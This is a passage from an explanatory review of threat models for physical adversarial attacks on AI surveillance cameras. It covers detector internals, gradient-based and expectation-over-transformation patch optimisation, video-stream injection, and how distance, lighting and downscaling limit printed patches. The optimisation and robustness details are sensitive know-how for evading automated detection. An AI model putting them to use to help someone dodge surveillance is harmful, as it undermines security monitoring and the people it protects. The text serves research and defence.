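# Threat models for physical adversarial attacks on surveillance cameras: lighting, distance and detection by bystanders

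## How camera recognition works and how it can be attacked

Many surveillance cameras now send video to software that detects people, tracks them from frame to frame and, in some installations, compares their faces with a stored list. An adversarial attack on such a system is a deliberate change to its input that makes the software miss or misidentify someone.

In a digital attack, the attacker alters the pixel values of an image or video stream. In a physical attack, the attacker alters the scene, the person or the light before the camera records it. Whatever brings the attack into the scene, such as a shirt, a pair of glasses or a projected light, is called its carrier. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* that most research has concentrated on digital attacks because physical ones are harder to carry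 out. People who run cameras need to know how well an attack that works on image files also works in front of a real camera and real people, which digital tests alone cannot show.

### One frame, from the scene to the alert

When a person crosses a car park at dusk, light reflects off their coat and passes through the camera's lens, which focuses it on a sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. In an ordinary colour camera, each cell measures only red, green or blue. A processor in the camera fills in the missing colours, adjusts the exposure, suppresses noise and sharpens edges. An encoder then compresses the video, discarding fine detail that viewers rarely notice, to make it small enough to send over a network and store on a disk. An attacker can choose the coat but doesn't control any of these steps.

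The frame then reaches a detector, a model that draws boxes around people or objects and gives each box a confidence score. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, describe how one widely used detector, YOLOv2, divides the image into cells of 32 by 32 pixels and produces five candidate boxes for each cell. An image of 416 by 416 pixels therefore yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidates. Each candidate has a position, a width, a height, an objectness score, which estimates how likely the box is to hold any object, and a score for each class, such as person or dog. The software drops candidates that score below a threshold and removes near-duplicates. To hide a person, an attack has to push every candidate that covers them below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.4, lowering a candidate's score from 0.41 to 0.39 is enough to remove it.

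A tracker links the surviving boxes across frames into one path per person. If the system also identifies people, other software finds the face and a face matcher compares it with the faces of known people. The system reports a match only if the best score exceeds another threshold. A rule turns these outputs into an alert, for example when someone enters a closed yard at night or a face matches a watch list. In many installations, a guard or police officer then looks at the picture before anyone acts on the alert.

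Detecting a person, following a person and identifying a face are thus separate tasks, and an attack on one may leave the others working. Glasses that defeat a face matcher do not stop a detector from detecting the wearer's body. A shirt that defeats the body detector leaves the face visible, but this helps the operator only if the face software searches the whole frame. If the software receives only the regions that the body detector has marked, it cannot identify a person the detector has missed.

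Failures also differ in their consequences. In their review, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) note that a missed detection can suppress an alarm, while a corrupted track can attach one person's path to another's identity. A miss in a single frame may matter little if the system recovers the person's identity over time.

### How an attacker finds an adversarial example

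An adversarial example is roughly defined in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) as an input that closely resembles an ordinary one but changes the model's output to something the attacker wants. NIST is the US standards institute. Attackers usually find adversarial examples by adapting the method used to train models. During training, an algorithm computes the gradient, which measures how the model's error would change if each internal weight changed slightly, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the pixels instead, and adjusts the pixels to increase the error.

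The simplest version takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced what later authors call the fast method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, J the model's error and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel changes by ε in whichever direction raises the error.

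Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that such small steps suffice because much of a neural network behaves almost linearly, multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. If each input shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by ε times the sum of the weights' magnitudes, and that sum is large for an image with many thousands of pixels. In a toy classifier from Guesmi and colleagues, shifting each input by 0.5 raises the probability of class "A" from 12% to 82%. If a standard logistic curve converts the total into a probability, the total has risen from about −2 to about +1.5 through small contributions that all have the same sign. Random noise lacks this effect because its contributions mostly cancel. Researchers disagree about whether linearity is the whole explanation, and some point to gaps in the training data.

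The same account suggests why attacks are harder to carry out through a camera. The effects of small pixel changes add up only while the changes stay aligned with the model's weights, and printing, blur and compression disturb thousands of them at once. Attackers in the physical world have therefore mostly given up on invisible changes and use a patch, which is a printed pattern computed to make a recognition model fail. People can see the patch and it covers only a limited area, but attackers can alter that area as strongly as they like.

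### Knowledge, transfer and success

Computing a gradient requires access to the model. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the target, while a black-box attack assumes little or none, perhaps only the ability to submit images and read the results. NIST describes white-box tests as a check against worst-case adversaries and black-box attacks as the more practical kind. An outsider who cannot inspect the target can compute an attack on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. An attack is said to transfer when it works on a model other than the one used to compute it.

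Researchers count a detection as correct if its box overlaps enough with the box a human annotator drew. For example, if an annotator draws a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high around a pedestrian, the detector might return a box of the same size, 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so their overlap, known as intersection over union, is 0.67. Many tests accept a detection at 0.5 or above, so this one would count as correct.

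Suppose the pedestrian walks past for 100 frames and the detector misses 5 of them, a baseline miss rate of 5%. The pedestrian walks past again with a patch computed on that detector, which now misses 65 frames. The attack success rate is 65%, but the patch accounts for only about 60 percentage points of it. On the same two walks, a second detector misses 5 frames without the patch and 15 with it, so the attack transfers weakly. A lower threshold would reduce all the miss counts but cause more false alarms.

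Many papers report average precision instead, a score that combines missed people and false boxes across all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 100, and a successful attack lowers the score. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, by Bayer, Münch and Becker (2024), cautions that a patch may not work on other networks, since attackers usually compute it on one network with one dataset. The effect of a transferred patch can also be slight. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches not computed for detectors lowered the mean average precision of YOLOv11, a recent detector, only from 45.7 to 41.5.

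### History: from pixels to cardboard, 2013 to 2019

The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would move a correctly classified image into a wrong class, and in the networks they studied they found a barely visible one for every image they tried. On handwritten digits, an average distortion of about 0.06 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 cut one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise more than ten times as strong made the digits hard for people to read, yet about half were still classified correctly. (A second group, led by Battista Biggio, found a similar gradient method independently in the same year.)

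The same paper found that attacks transferred unevenly between models. Digits altered to defeat one model produced error rates of 2% to 87% in the others. The lower rates are weak evidence of transfer, since one of those models misclassified about a fifth of the digits without any attack.

All of this happened inside a computer. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to Inception v3, a classifier of everyday objects. They compared the fast method with a slower one that takes many small steps towards the class the model considers least likely. Two of their test conditions, each with 102 randomly chosen images, came out very differently:

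| Share of images classified correctly | Clean file | Attacked file | Photo of clean print | Photo of attacked print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast method, pixel changes up to 16 out of 255 | 85.3% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% |
| Least-likely-class method, changes up to 8 out of 255 | 78.4% | 0.0% | 76.5% | 69.6% |

The slower method worked perfectly on digital files but was nearly useless on photographed prints, where it lowered accuracy by 7 points instead of 78. The cruder, faster method lowered accuracy by 49 points on files and 43 on prints. Kurakin and colleagues also calculated a "destruction rate", the share of successful adversarial images that stop working after being printed and photographed. It was 12.5% for the fast method and 86.3% for the slower one. They suggest that finer perturbations are easier to destroy.

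The test conditions favored the attacker, with flat pages, normal indoor light and a camera pointing almost straight at the paper. Even so, an attacker cannot count on perturbations surviving printing and photography. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six images and a newer phone, and printing destroyed the ordinary digital perturbations, including those made with the fast method. Attacks computed to account for both steps did work, often reducing accuracy to zero, but they performed poorly as digital files.

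Also in 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues showed in *Accessorize to a Crime* that a person could make face recognition software fail by wearing printed eyeglass frames. They also required that people standing nearby or watching the camera feed not notice the attack, a requirement that earlier work on image files could ignore.

In 2019, Thys and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium extended this research to surveillance cameras with a patch designed to hide people from YOLOv2. Earlier attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike. People differ in build, clothing and pose, so the group computed a single pattern over many photographs of pedestrians. During the computation, they randomly varied the patch's angle, size, brightness and noise to imitate how it might appear on camera. The finished patch was about 40 centimetres square, and a person could hold it in front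 of their body on a piece of cardboard.

The researchers computed patches to lower several of the detector's scores. Patches that lowered the score for the class "person" tended to make the detector classify the person as something else, and one looked like a teddy bear, which was also a class the detector was trained to recognize. The patch that lowered the objectness score worked best. At a threshold of 0.4, it cut the share of people detected from 100% to 26.5%.

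That figure is widely cited, but it needs careful reading. The baseline is 100% by construction, because the group used the detector's own output on the unaltered photographs as the correct answer. A patch of random noise in the same place lowered detection to 87.1%, so about 13 of the 74 lost points come from simply covering part of the body. Most importantly, the group measured these results digitally, by pasting the patch into image files from a standard pedestrian dataset. They tried the printed cardboard only in example footage, where by their account it worked "quite well" if the person held it in the right position, and they gave no success rate for it. The patch also did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

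Newer detectors are not always more resistant to patches. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested white-box patches against eleven undefended models, again on image files. With the patches applied, average precision for people was 21.7 for YOLOv2, 46.0 for YOLOv5 and 65.1 for YOLOv7, but only 4.6 for Deformable DETR, which is also newer than YOLOv2.

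Direct comparisons of digital and physical tests are less common than digital tests, but they give reason to distrust a digital score taken alone. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) changed the colour of the light on an indoor scene containing a printed patch, then imitated the change in software as closely as they could. The detector's mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.40 in the real scene and 0.14 in the imitation, so the software test greatly overstated the patch's effect. The ranking of attacks can also change. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026), a study of vehicles filmed from above, the patch design that worked best on image files was generally not the most effective after deployment.

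## Threat models: what digital and physical attackers can control

An attack can work on image files and fail in front of a camera because digital and physical attackers control different things. A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what they know about the system, what they can change, when they act and who may notice. A success rate means little without these details, since a pattern that hides a person in 65% of frames might have been used by an engineer with a copy of the detector and a folder of photographs, or by a stranger crossing a car park while a guard watched.

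The stranger probably wants to cross without setting off an alert, so any error that prevents detection is enough. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, call this an untargeted attack. A targeted attack needs one particular error, such as a face matcher mistaking the stranger for a named employee. The stranger may know anything from the detector's weights to just the brand name on the camera housing. They can change their coat but not the video file, and they have to prepare the coat beforehand. They may meet a guard or a passer-by, and someone may review the recording later.

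### The digital objective

For an attacker who can edit the image itself, researchers usually write the task like this:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

As in the fast method's formula, x is the image and y is its correct label. L is the model's loss, a measure of its error, which that formula called J. δ (delta) lists the change to each pixel value, so x + δ is the altered image. The bars ‖ ‖ denote a norm, a rule that turns all the changes into one number for their overall size, and ε (epsilon) is the limit on that number. The attacker makes the model's error as large as possible without changing the image by more than ε.

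Researchers use several norms to measure the size of δ. Suppose δ changes three pixel values by +4, −3 and 0. The maximum norm is the size of the largest change, 4. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squares, 5. A third measure is the number of values changed, here 2. Under the maximum norm, the fast method gives an approximate answer in one step. The slower method of Kurakin and colleagues takes small steps and, after each one, pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. Neither method is guaranteed to find the worst possible δ, so a failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later work found to be weaker than first reported.

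The limit ε is a proxy for whether a person would notice the change, and a program can check it without anyone looking at the picture. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should ignore differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, because an 8-bit image cannot record them. Kurakin and colleagues first tried changes as large as 128 out of 255, but limited their later experiments, including those with printed photographs, to 16. They judged that people would see changes of up to that size as slight noise, if they saw them at all.

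The norm limit is a poor match for human sight. Moving a whole photograph sideways by one pixel usually counts as a large change under any of these norms, yet hardly anyone would notice it, while other changes of the same size can ruin the picture. Whether people notice a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to look closely. Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues explain that the norm limit began as a toy problem that would be easy to score.

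### Attacks on the video stream

The formula leaves out how the altered image reaches the model. Kurakin and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that all earlier work on neural networks had assumed the attacker could feed the image in directly. With a live camera, the attacker has to break in somewhere between the sensor and the software. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) studies software that recognises actions in live video, and assumes that the attacker either intercepts the stream or has already planted malware that alters it before classification. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (Hasan, Salek and colleagues, 2026) assumes unauthorised access to the stream or to an edge device, a computer installed near the camera.

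Even with that access, live video is harder to attack than a stored file, because the attacker doesn't know what the next frame will contain and has to supply changes as fast as frames arrive. The classifier that Li and colleagues attacked also reads video in clips of 16 frames, and an outsider can't tell where each clip begins. They solved both problems by computing in advance one set of changes that works on unseen video wherever the clips start. These changes made the classifier mislabel over 80% of the targeted actions, while it still labelled most others correctly. However, they tested the attack on public datasets of recorded clips and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the model and its training data.

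An attacker who can alter the video stream may not need an adversarial example. Hasan and colleagues note that editing an object out of the frames hides it from human viewers as well as from the detector. A conventional adversarial change leaves the person in plain view. At least one documented crime relied on a hijacked camera feed. According to AVID (2023), a public database of AI failures, two people in China used one to get past the facial recognition that protected a local government's tax system. They then sent invoices through a shell company and, from 2018, collected $77 million. That system checked the identity of people who wanted access, so the case is only indirect evidence about cameras that watch a street or a yard.

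Biometrics specialists treat the two routes separately. ID Tech Wire's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks* describes presentation attacks, in which someone shows a fraudulent artefact to the sensor, and injection attacks, which bypass the sensor and manipulate the data. A European specification, CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), covers injection and complements older standards for presentation attacks. The distinction is useful to camera operators because encrypted links and well-protected devices make injection harder but don't prevent physical attacks, such as wearing a coat with an adversarial pattern.

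### The physical objective and expectation over transformation

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) says that access to a model's input is difficult to obtain in the real world, but that digital attacks are the basis for physical ones. A physical attacker still uses the loss and its gradient but can no longer set pixels. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) lists the obstacles to physical attacks. Printing loses fine detail, light changes unpredictably, and bodies bend, turn and pass behind things. One site may have several cameras with different lenses and settings, and a recognition system may combine evidence from the face and the gait.

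The attacker therefore looks for a pattern that does well on average over many conditions:

maximise E[L(t(x, δ), y)] over printable δ, with t drawn at random from T

In this version, δ is a pattern on a carrier. One set of conditions, such as 8 metres away, 20 degrees to the side and overcast, is t, and t(x, δ) is the picture a camera would record under those conditions. T is the whole range of conditions with their probabilities, and E is the average over that range. A requirement that the pattern be printable replaces ε. Nguyen and colleagues write the same idea as a sum that the attacker minimises. One term penalises correct detections, and the other penalises patterns that are unprintable, rough or unnatural.

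Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced this method as expectation over transformation. It runs as a loop:

1. The attacker chooses the range of distances, angles, lights and other conditions.
2. A program draws a few sets of conditions at random from that range.
3. It simulates how the pattern would look to a camera under each set.
4. The target model processes the simulated pictures, and the program averages the losses.
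5. The program works backwards through the model and the simulation to find how a small change to each part of the pattern would affect that average.
6. It changes the pattern slightly in the direction that raises the average loss, then returns to step 2 and draws again.

Drawing new views at random in each round keeps the pattern from fitting only a few of them. A detail that helps at both 3 and 10 metres grows stronger with each round, but one that helps at 3 metres and does equal harm at 10 gains nothing on average. Thys and colleagues used the same principle when they randomly varied their patch. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), a paper on face recognition, calls this method the standard pipeline for physical attacks.

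Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle coloured to be classified as a rifle and a baseball coloured to be classified as an espresso. They took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints and ran them through Inception v3, the classifier that Kurakin and colleagues had used. It labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs, as something else in 16 and as a turtle in 2. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59, as something else in 31 and as a baseball in 10. It had labelled unaltered copies of both objects correctly every time. The baseball's success rate is therefore 59% for a targeted attack, which counts only the espresso label, and 90% for an untargeted one, which counts any wrong label.

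The researchers had full access to the classifier, which labels pictures of objects and doesn't search a scene for people. They computed the colours for simulated camera distances between 2.5 and 3 units only. They warn that the method guarantees nothing outside the chosen range, and that a wider range generally requires a larger change to the object. If the range is too wide, no pattern will work. This helps explain why physical attacks tend to be easy to see. Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, also say that physical attacks are conspicuous because they need to survive changes in light, pose and distance.

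The simulation may also represent the physical world poorly. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digitally applied patches lowered the average confidence of object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, but the same patches printed as stickers lowered it only to 0.90. In tests on real people in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), even the better patches remained sensitive to lighting, pose and position.

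### What a good average can hide

A pattern can have a good average and still fail every time under some conditions. Imagine a yard with four zones and two patterns, each with a given chance that the detector misses the wearer:

| | Near, sunlit | Near, shaded | Far, sunlit | Far, shaded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 95% | 90% | 85% | 0% | 67.5% |
| Pattern B | 60% | 60% | 55% | 55% | 57.5% |

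An attacker who goes by the average success rate will choose pattern A. (Expectation over transformation averages losses instead of success rates, but it can lead to the same choice.) If the wearer has to cross all four zones and a single detection raises the alert, pattern A never gets through, because the detector always finds the wearer in the far shaded zone. Pattern B gets through 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 11% of the time, if the result in one zone doesn't affect the others, so it is the bigger threat in this yard despite its lower average.

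Real patches behave similarly. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached printed patches to seven objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took an average of about 305 photographs of each. The attack succeeded in 45.26% of the photographs overall. At distances under a metre, it succeeded in 62.57% of those taken nearly head-on but 0.19% of those taken from more than 45 degrees to the side. A common software test, which warps the flat patch and pastes it onto a picture, had predicted a success rate of 59.85% for these side views.

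Yuan and Zhang propose measuring a patch's "operational envelope", the viewing conditions in which it works once it is in place. They tested photographs of objects on a classifier, so their percentages don't indicate how well clothing would hide a person from a detector. The percentages are still a good reason for an operator to ask for separate results for each viewing condition.

Attackers can also optimise for the conditions in which their patterns work worst. *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) treats expectation over transformation as the special case in which every transformation has equal weight. Giving more weight to the hardest transformations raised attack success across groups of transformations by 9.39% on average, in digital tests on small images. In *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022)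 found that some transformations still defeated objects computed with the averaging method, so they searched for the most harmful transformations and optimised against those. They attacked models that recognise 3D scans, so the gain may not carry over to cameras. Still, an operator cannot rely on the weak spots of today's patterns to last, since an attacker who finds them can optimise against them.

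### Digital and physical attackers compared

In published research, digital attackers get much of their advantage from working on stored files. An attacker who breaks into a live stream loses part of that advantage, and one who stands in front of the camera loses most of it.

| | Editing stored files in a test | Editing a live stream | Changing the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The files and often the model | The camera, the network or the computer that analyses the video | A place within the camera's view |
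| Control over pixels | Exact, for every pixel | Exact, but at the frame rate and without knowing what comes next | Indirect, and mostly limited to the area the carrier covers or lights |
| Repeat attempts | Practically unlimited | Many, until someone discovers the intrusion | Few, since each one means another visit |
| Feedback | The model's exact scores | Scores, if the intruder can also read the software's output | Often none, or only a guard's reaction |
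| Exposure to witnesses | None | Staff who watch the video, but nobody at the scene | Bystanders, guards, camera staff and anyone who later views the recording |

An attacker who can try many times may not need a pattern. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes for an ordinary error. Suppose a detector has a 5% chance of missing a person for an entire crossing. If crossings are independent, someone who crosses 20 times has a 64% chance of going unseen at least once, but will also set off 19 alerts on average. A person in a guarded yard cannot ignore those failures the way a researcher testing stored images can.

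### What the input has to look like

Neither ε nor printability settles what a human observer would accept. Gilmer and colleagues approach this through the attacker's "action space", the set of inputs the attacker may use. They describe five, which run roughly from the strictest to the loosest:

- Indistinguishable perturbation: the attacker starts from a given input and may change it only in ways that no person could detect.
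- Content-preserving perturbation: the attacker starts from a given input and may change it visibly, as long as the content survives. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture, because their viewers only want to see the fight.
- Non-suspicious input: the attacker may use anything that a person would take for a real input.
- Content-constrained input: the attacker may use anything that carries a certain payload, as a spam email has to carry its advertisement.
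- Unconstrained input: the attacker may use anything at all, for example to unlock a stolen phone in private.

A disguise is a non-suspicious input if guards are present. In an example from Gilmer and colleagues, cameras search for the faces of banned people, while guards who don't know all those faces watch for odd behaviour. The intruders can look like anybody, provided they look like a real person with a mostly uncovered face. If nobody is watching, the same attempt is an unconstrained input. The same distinction applies to a patterned shirt. Having to make a physical shirt is a separate restriction that can apply in any of the five categories.

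An edited video stream is harder to classify. An attacker who adds faint changes to every pixel is aiming for an indistinguishable perturbation. Removing a person from the picture changes its content, but the result must still look real to anyone watching, so it is a non-suspicious input. If no one ever watches the video, the edit is unconstrained.

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real system that an attacker could defeat only with an indistinguishable change, although much of the research on defences assumed this requirement. They compare subtly altering a stop sign with knocking it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Their objection also applies to surveillance, where a computed pattern matters only if it gives the attacker an advantage that ordinary concealment doesn't. The wearer might, for example, pass for an ordinary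 visitor, depending on what bystanders notice.

### Who moves first

A defender can train its model against an attack that is fixed in advance. Gilmer and colleagues reason that any attack-generating procedure that ignores the defender's model will produce inputs of a particular kind, which the defender can sample and train on. Suppose a shop sells thousands of copies of one adversarial shirt. A camera company could buy a few, film its staff wearing them, label the staff as people and retrain its detector. If the retraining works, every copy of the shirt loses its effect on that detector.

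The attacker gains the advantage when the defender moves first. If a detector stays unchanged for years, an attacker with a copy has plenty of time to compute a pattern against that exact model. If the defender then retrains it, an attacker who obtains the update can compute a new pattern. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish reactive defences, which adapt to attacks already in use, from proactive ones, which have to withstand attacks that don't exist yet.

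Reactive defence is more promising against printed patterns than against edits to a video stream, because a printed pattern cannot change in response. Yuan and Zhang assume in their threat model that the attacker cannot alter the patch once it is in place. But training on one shirt's pattern may not help against the next, and somebody has to notice the shirt first, which is difficult when the only symptom is a missing alert.

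### Four questions specific to surveillance

In their 2026 review, Dela Cruz and colleagues classify attacks on surveillance systems by four features. They also point to carriers that can change after deployment, such as patches that the attacker triggers and clothing that looks harmless until heat activates it.

"Task persistence" is whether the system analyses single frames or combines evidence about a person across many. "Sensing modality" is the type of camera, which may record colour, heat or both. The "physical carrier" ranges from printed patches and whole garments to heated devices. The "operational objective" is the failure the attacker wants, such as a missed person, many false detections or a path assigned to the wrong person.

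Thys and colleagues used a printed carrier, a cardboard patch, to attack single frames from a colour camera and cause a missed detection. Even a high success rate for such a patch is weak evidence that it would work at a site that tracks people for several minutes or pairs colour cameras with thermal ones. Conversely, Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that an attack with modest results per frame can be more serious if it causes lasting confusion about identity.

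Most of the work they cite in their infrared category concerns thermal cameras, which record the heat that bodies and objects give off. Many ordinary surveillance cameras instead emit and record near-infrared light at night, and a carrier that works on one type may have no effect on the other.

The four features also leave out the attacker's knowledge. An attack computed from a detector's weights can get the same labels as one computed without them, even though an outsider could obtain the weights of only some operators' detectors.

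## Distance, viewing angle and body movement

An attacker has little control over how large the pattern appears in the image. It looks smaller at a distance and narrower when the wearer turns, and walking bends the cloth and hides parts of the pattern. *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (2025) found that lighting and a person's distance, angle and height change a pedestrian detector's confidence even when the person wears no adversarial pattern. If a detector misses someone wearing a pattern at 30 metres, the distance may therefore have contributed more than the pattern.

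### Pixel density

Seen from above, a camera's view is a wedge that widens with distance. A line down the middle divides the wedge into two right-angled triangles. At any distance, each triangle is as wide as that distance multiplied by the tangent of half the field of view, and the strip that the camera sees is twice as wide. Dividing the image's width in pixels by the strip's width in metres gives the pixel density, the number of pixels that cover one metre at the person's distance:

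pixel density = image width in pixels / (2 × distance × tan(half the field of view))

Suppose a camera records images 1,920 pixels wide and has a 90-degree horizontal view. The strip it sees is twice as wide as its distance from the camera, so the pixel density per metre is 960 divided by the distance in metres. At 10 metres, the strip is 20 metres wide and the density is 96 pixels per metre. A patch 40 centimetres wide, like the cardboard one that Thys and colleagues made, would be about 38 pixels wide in the image.

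The detector often gets less than that, because the software shrinks each frame to save computing time. If it reduces the frame to 640 pixels across, only a third of the patch's width in pixels remains:

| Distance | Pixel density | Patch width, full frame | Patch width, shrunken frame | Height of a 1.7-metre person, shrunken frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 192 per metre | 77 pixels | 26 pixels | 109 pixels |
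| 10 m | 96 per metre | 38 pixels | 13 pixels | 54 pixels |
| 30 m | 32 per metre | 13 pixels | 4 pixels | 18 pixels |

The patch's area shrinks with the square of the distance. In the scaled-down frame, it covers about 650 pixels at 5 metres and 18 at 30 metres. At 30 metres, the person is little more than half as tall as one of the 32-pixel cells in YOLOv2's grid.

A distance in metres is therefore hard to interpret without the camera's field of view and the resolution at which the detector receives its frames. Narrowing the view from 90 to 53 degrees doubles the pixel density, so the patch looks as large at 10 metres as it did at 5. Doubling the image width to 3,840 pixels also doubles the density in the recording, but it makes no difference to a detector that receives every frame at 640 pixels.

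### What the surveillance standard requires

Installers also use pixel density to plan camera sites. They often refer to IEC 62676-4, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Axis' *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2014*, a camera maker's guide to the 2014 edition, covers four of that edition's levels, which are detect (25 pixels per metre), observe (63), recognise (125) and identify (250). The second edition, IEC's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2025), has seven levels, and Axis' *Pixel density based on IEC 62676-4:2025* (2026) lists their values. Both editions will stay in use for a while. Slovakia's national standards office, for example, adopted the new text in ÚNMS SR's *Video surveillance systems for use in security applications* (2026) but will not withdraw the old one until 30 November 2028.

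The last two columns below apply the levels to the example camera and the 40-centimetre patch.

| Pixels per metre | 2014 level | 2025 level | Farthest distance | Patch width, full frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | | Overview: see whether something is moving | 48 m | 8 pixels |
| 25 | Detect | | 38 m | 10 pixels |
| 40 | | Outline: see which way it is moving | 24 m | 16 pixels |
| 63 | Observe | | 15 m | 25 pixels |
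| 80 | | Discern: tell people, vehicles and animals apart | 12 m | 32 pixels |
| 125 | Recognise | Perceive: follow movements, without personal characteristics | 7.7 m | 50 pixels |
| 250 | Identify | Characterise: describe type of person, gait and behaviour | 3.8 m | 100 pixels |
| 500 | | Validate: confirm a known person | 1.9 m | 200 pixels |
| 1,500 | | Scrutinise: establish identity with high certainty | 0.6 m | 600 pixels |

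The old edition set 125 pixels per metre as the density at which a viewer should be able to tell whether they had seen a person before. The new edition requires 500 pixels per metre to confirm the identity of a known person, which the example camera reaches only within 2 metres.

Axis stresses that these levels apply to people watching video, and that software needs different ones. The values still show how much less detail a detector may have than a guard viewing the same scene. At 12 metres, a guard viewing the recording at full size has enough detail to tell that the figure is a person, and the patch on their chest is 32 pixels wide. In the shrunken frame that the detector processes, the patch is 11 pixels wide and the person is about 45 pixels tall.

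### Why coarse patterns survive shrinking

Shrinking an image averages groups of neighbouring pixels. A group with equal amounts of black and white turns grey, while a black area larger than the group stays black. Engineers call fine alternating detail "high-frequency" and broad areas of colour "low-frequency".

For stripes that fade smoothly between light and dark, averaging leaves this share of the original contrast:

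|sin(πw/p)| / (πw/p)

Here w is the width of the area on the person that one pixel covers, and p is the width of one pair of stripes, light and dark together. In the example camera's shrunken frame, fine and coarse stripes come out very differently:

| Distance | Width covered by one pixel | Contrast left, 4 cm pairs | Contrast left, 20 cm pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1.6 cm | 77% | 99% |
| 10 m | 3.1 cm | 26% | 96% |
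| 30 m | 9.4 cm | 12% | 68% |

These percentages understate how poorly the camera records the fine stripes. An image needs at least two pixels per pair of stripes to represent them correctly, but at 10 metres each 4-centimetre pair spans only 1.3 pixels. The remaining contrast appears as false stripes, in pairs about 14 centimetres wide. Lens blur and compression, which the formula leaves out, remove more fine detail.

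*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* describes how to make a patch coarser by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour into single-coloured "superpixels" while computing it. Shrinking the patch then mixes colours mainly at the superpixels' borders. In a test on image files, the better of two such patches cut YOLOv2's average precision from 100 to 16.3, compared with 25.0 for the patch of Thys and colleagues. But with too few superpixels, the patch had little effect because the attacker had too little freedom to shape it.

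Shrinking is only part of what distance does. In 2024, Cheng, Hu and colleagues, in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, examined why earlier patterns did poorly at medium and long range. Attackers had usually imitated distance by making the pattern smaller in software, but light from a real distant pattern also passes through air and a lens, and the camera then processes the image. The air alone changes the colours:

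colour seen = object's colour × e^(−βd) + sky's colour × (1 − e^(−βd))

In this formula, d is the distance and β measures how strongly the air scatters light. If β × d is 0.1, the camera records about 90% of the object's own colour mixed with 10% of the sky's. Haze therefore weakens broad areas of colour as well as fine detail. A pattern computed without these effects is designed for a different image from the one the camera records, and the difference grows with distance.

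When Cheng, Hu and colleagues simulated distance more accurately, they found that making a pattern work at long range conflicted with making it work at short range. From a distance, the detector receives only the pattern's coarse structure, so that structure alone must fool it. Up close, the detector also receives the fine detail, and a different coarse structure may work best. The researchers reduced the conflict by shaping the coarse structure mainly for long range and the fine detail mainly for short range. They report that the resulting patterns worked against YOLOv5, Deformable DETR and Mask R-CNN in physical tests with five volunteers and a phone camera. The poor range of earlier patches was therefore partly due to how attackers had computed them.

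### Attack strength from half a metre to 30 metres

Some physical tests cover only distances shorter than those at which most surveillance cameras see people. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a printed patch 24 centimetres wide at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, which they describe as typical near, medium and far range for surveillance. At each distance, they ran 20 trials from each of three angles, head-on and 30 degrees to either side. The patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 metres and from the front.

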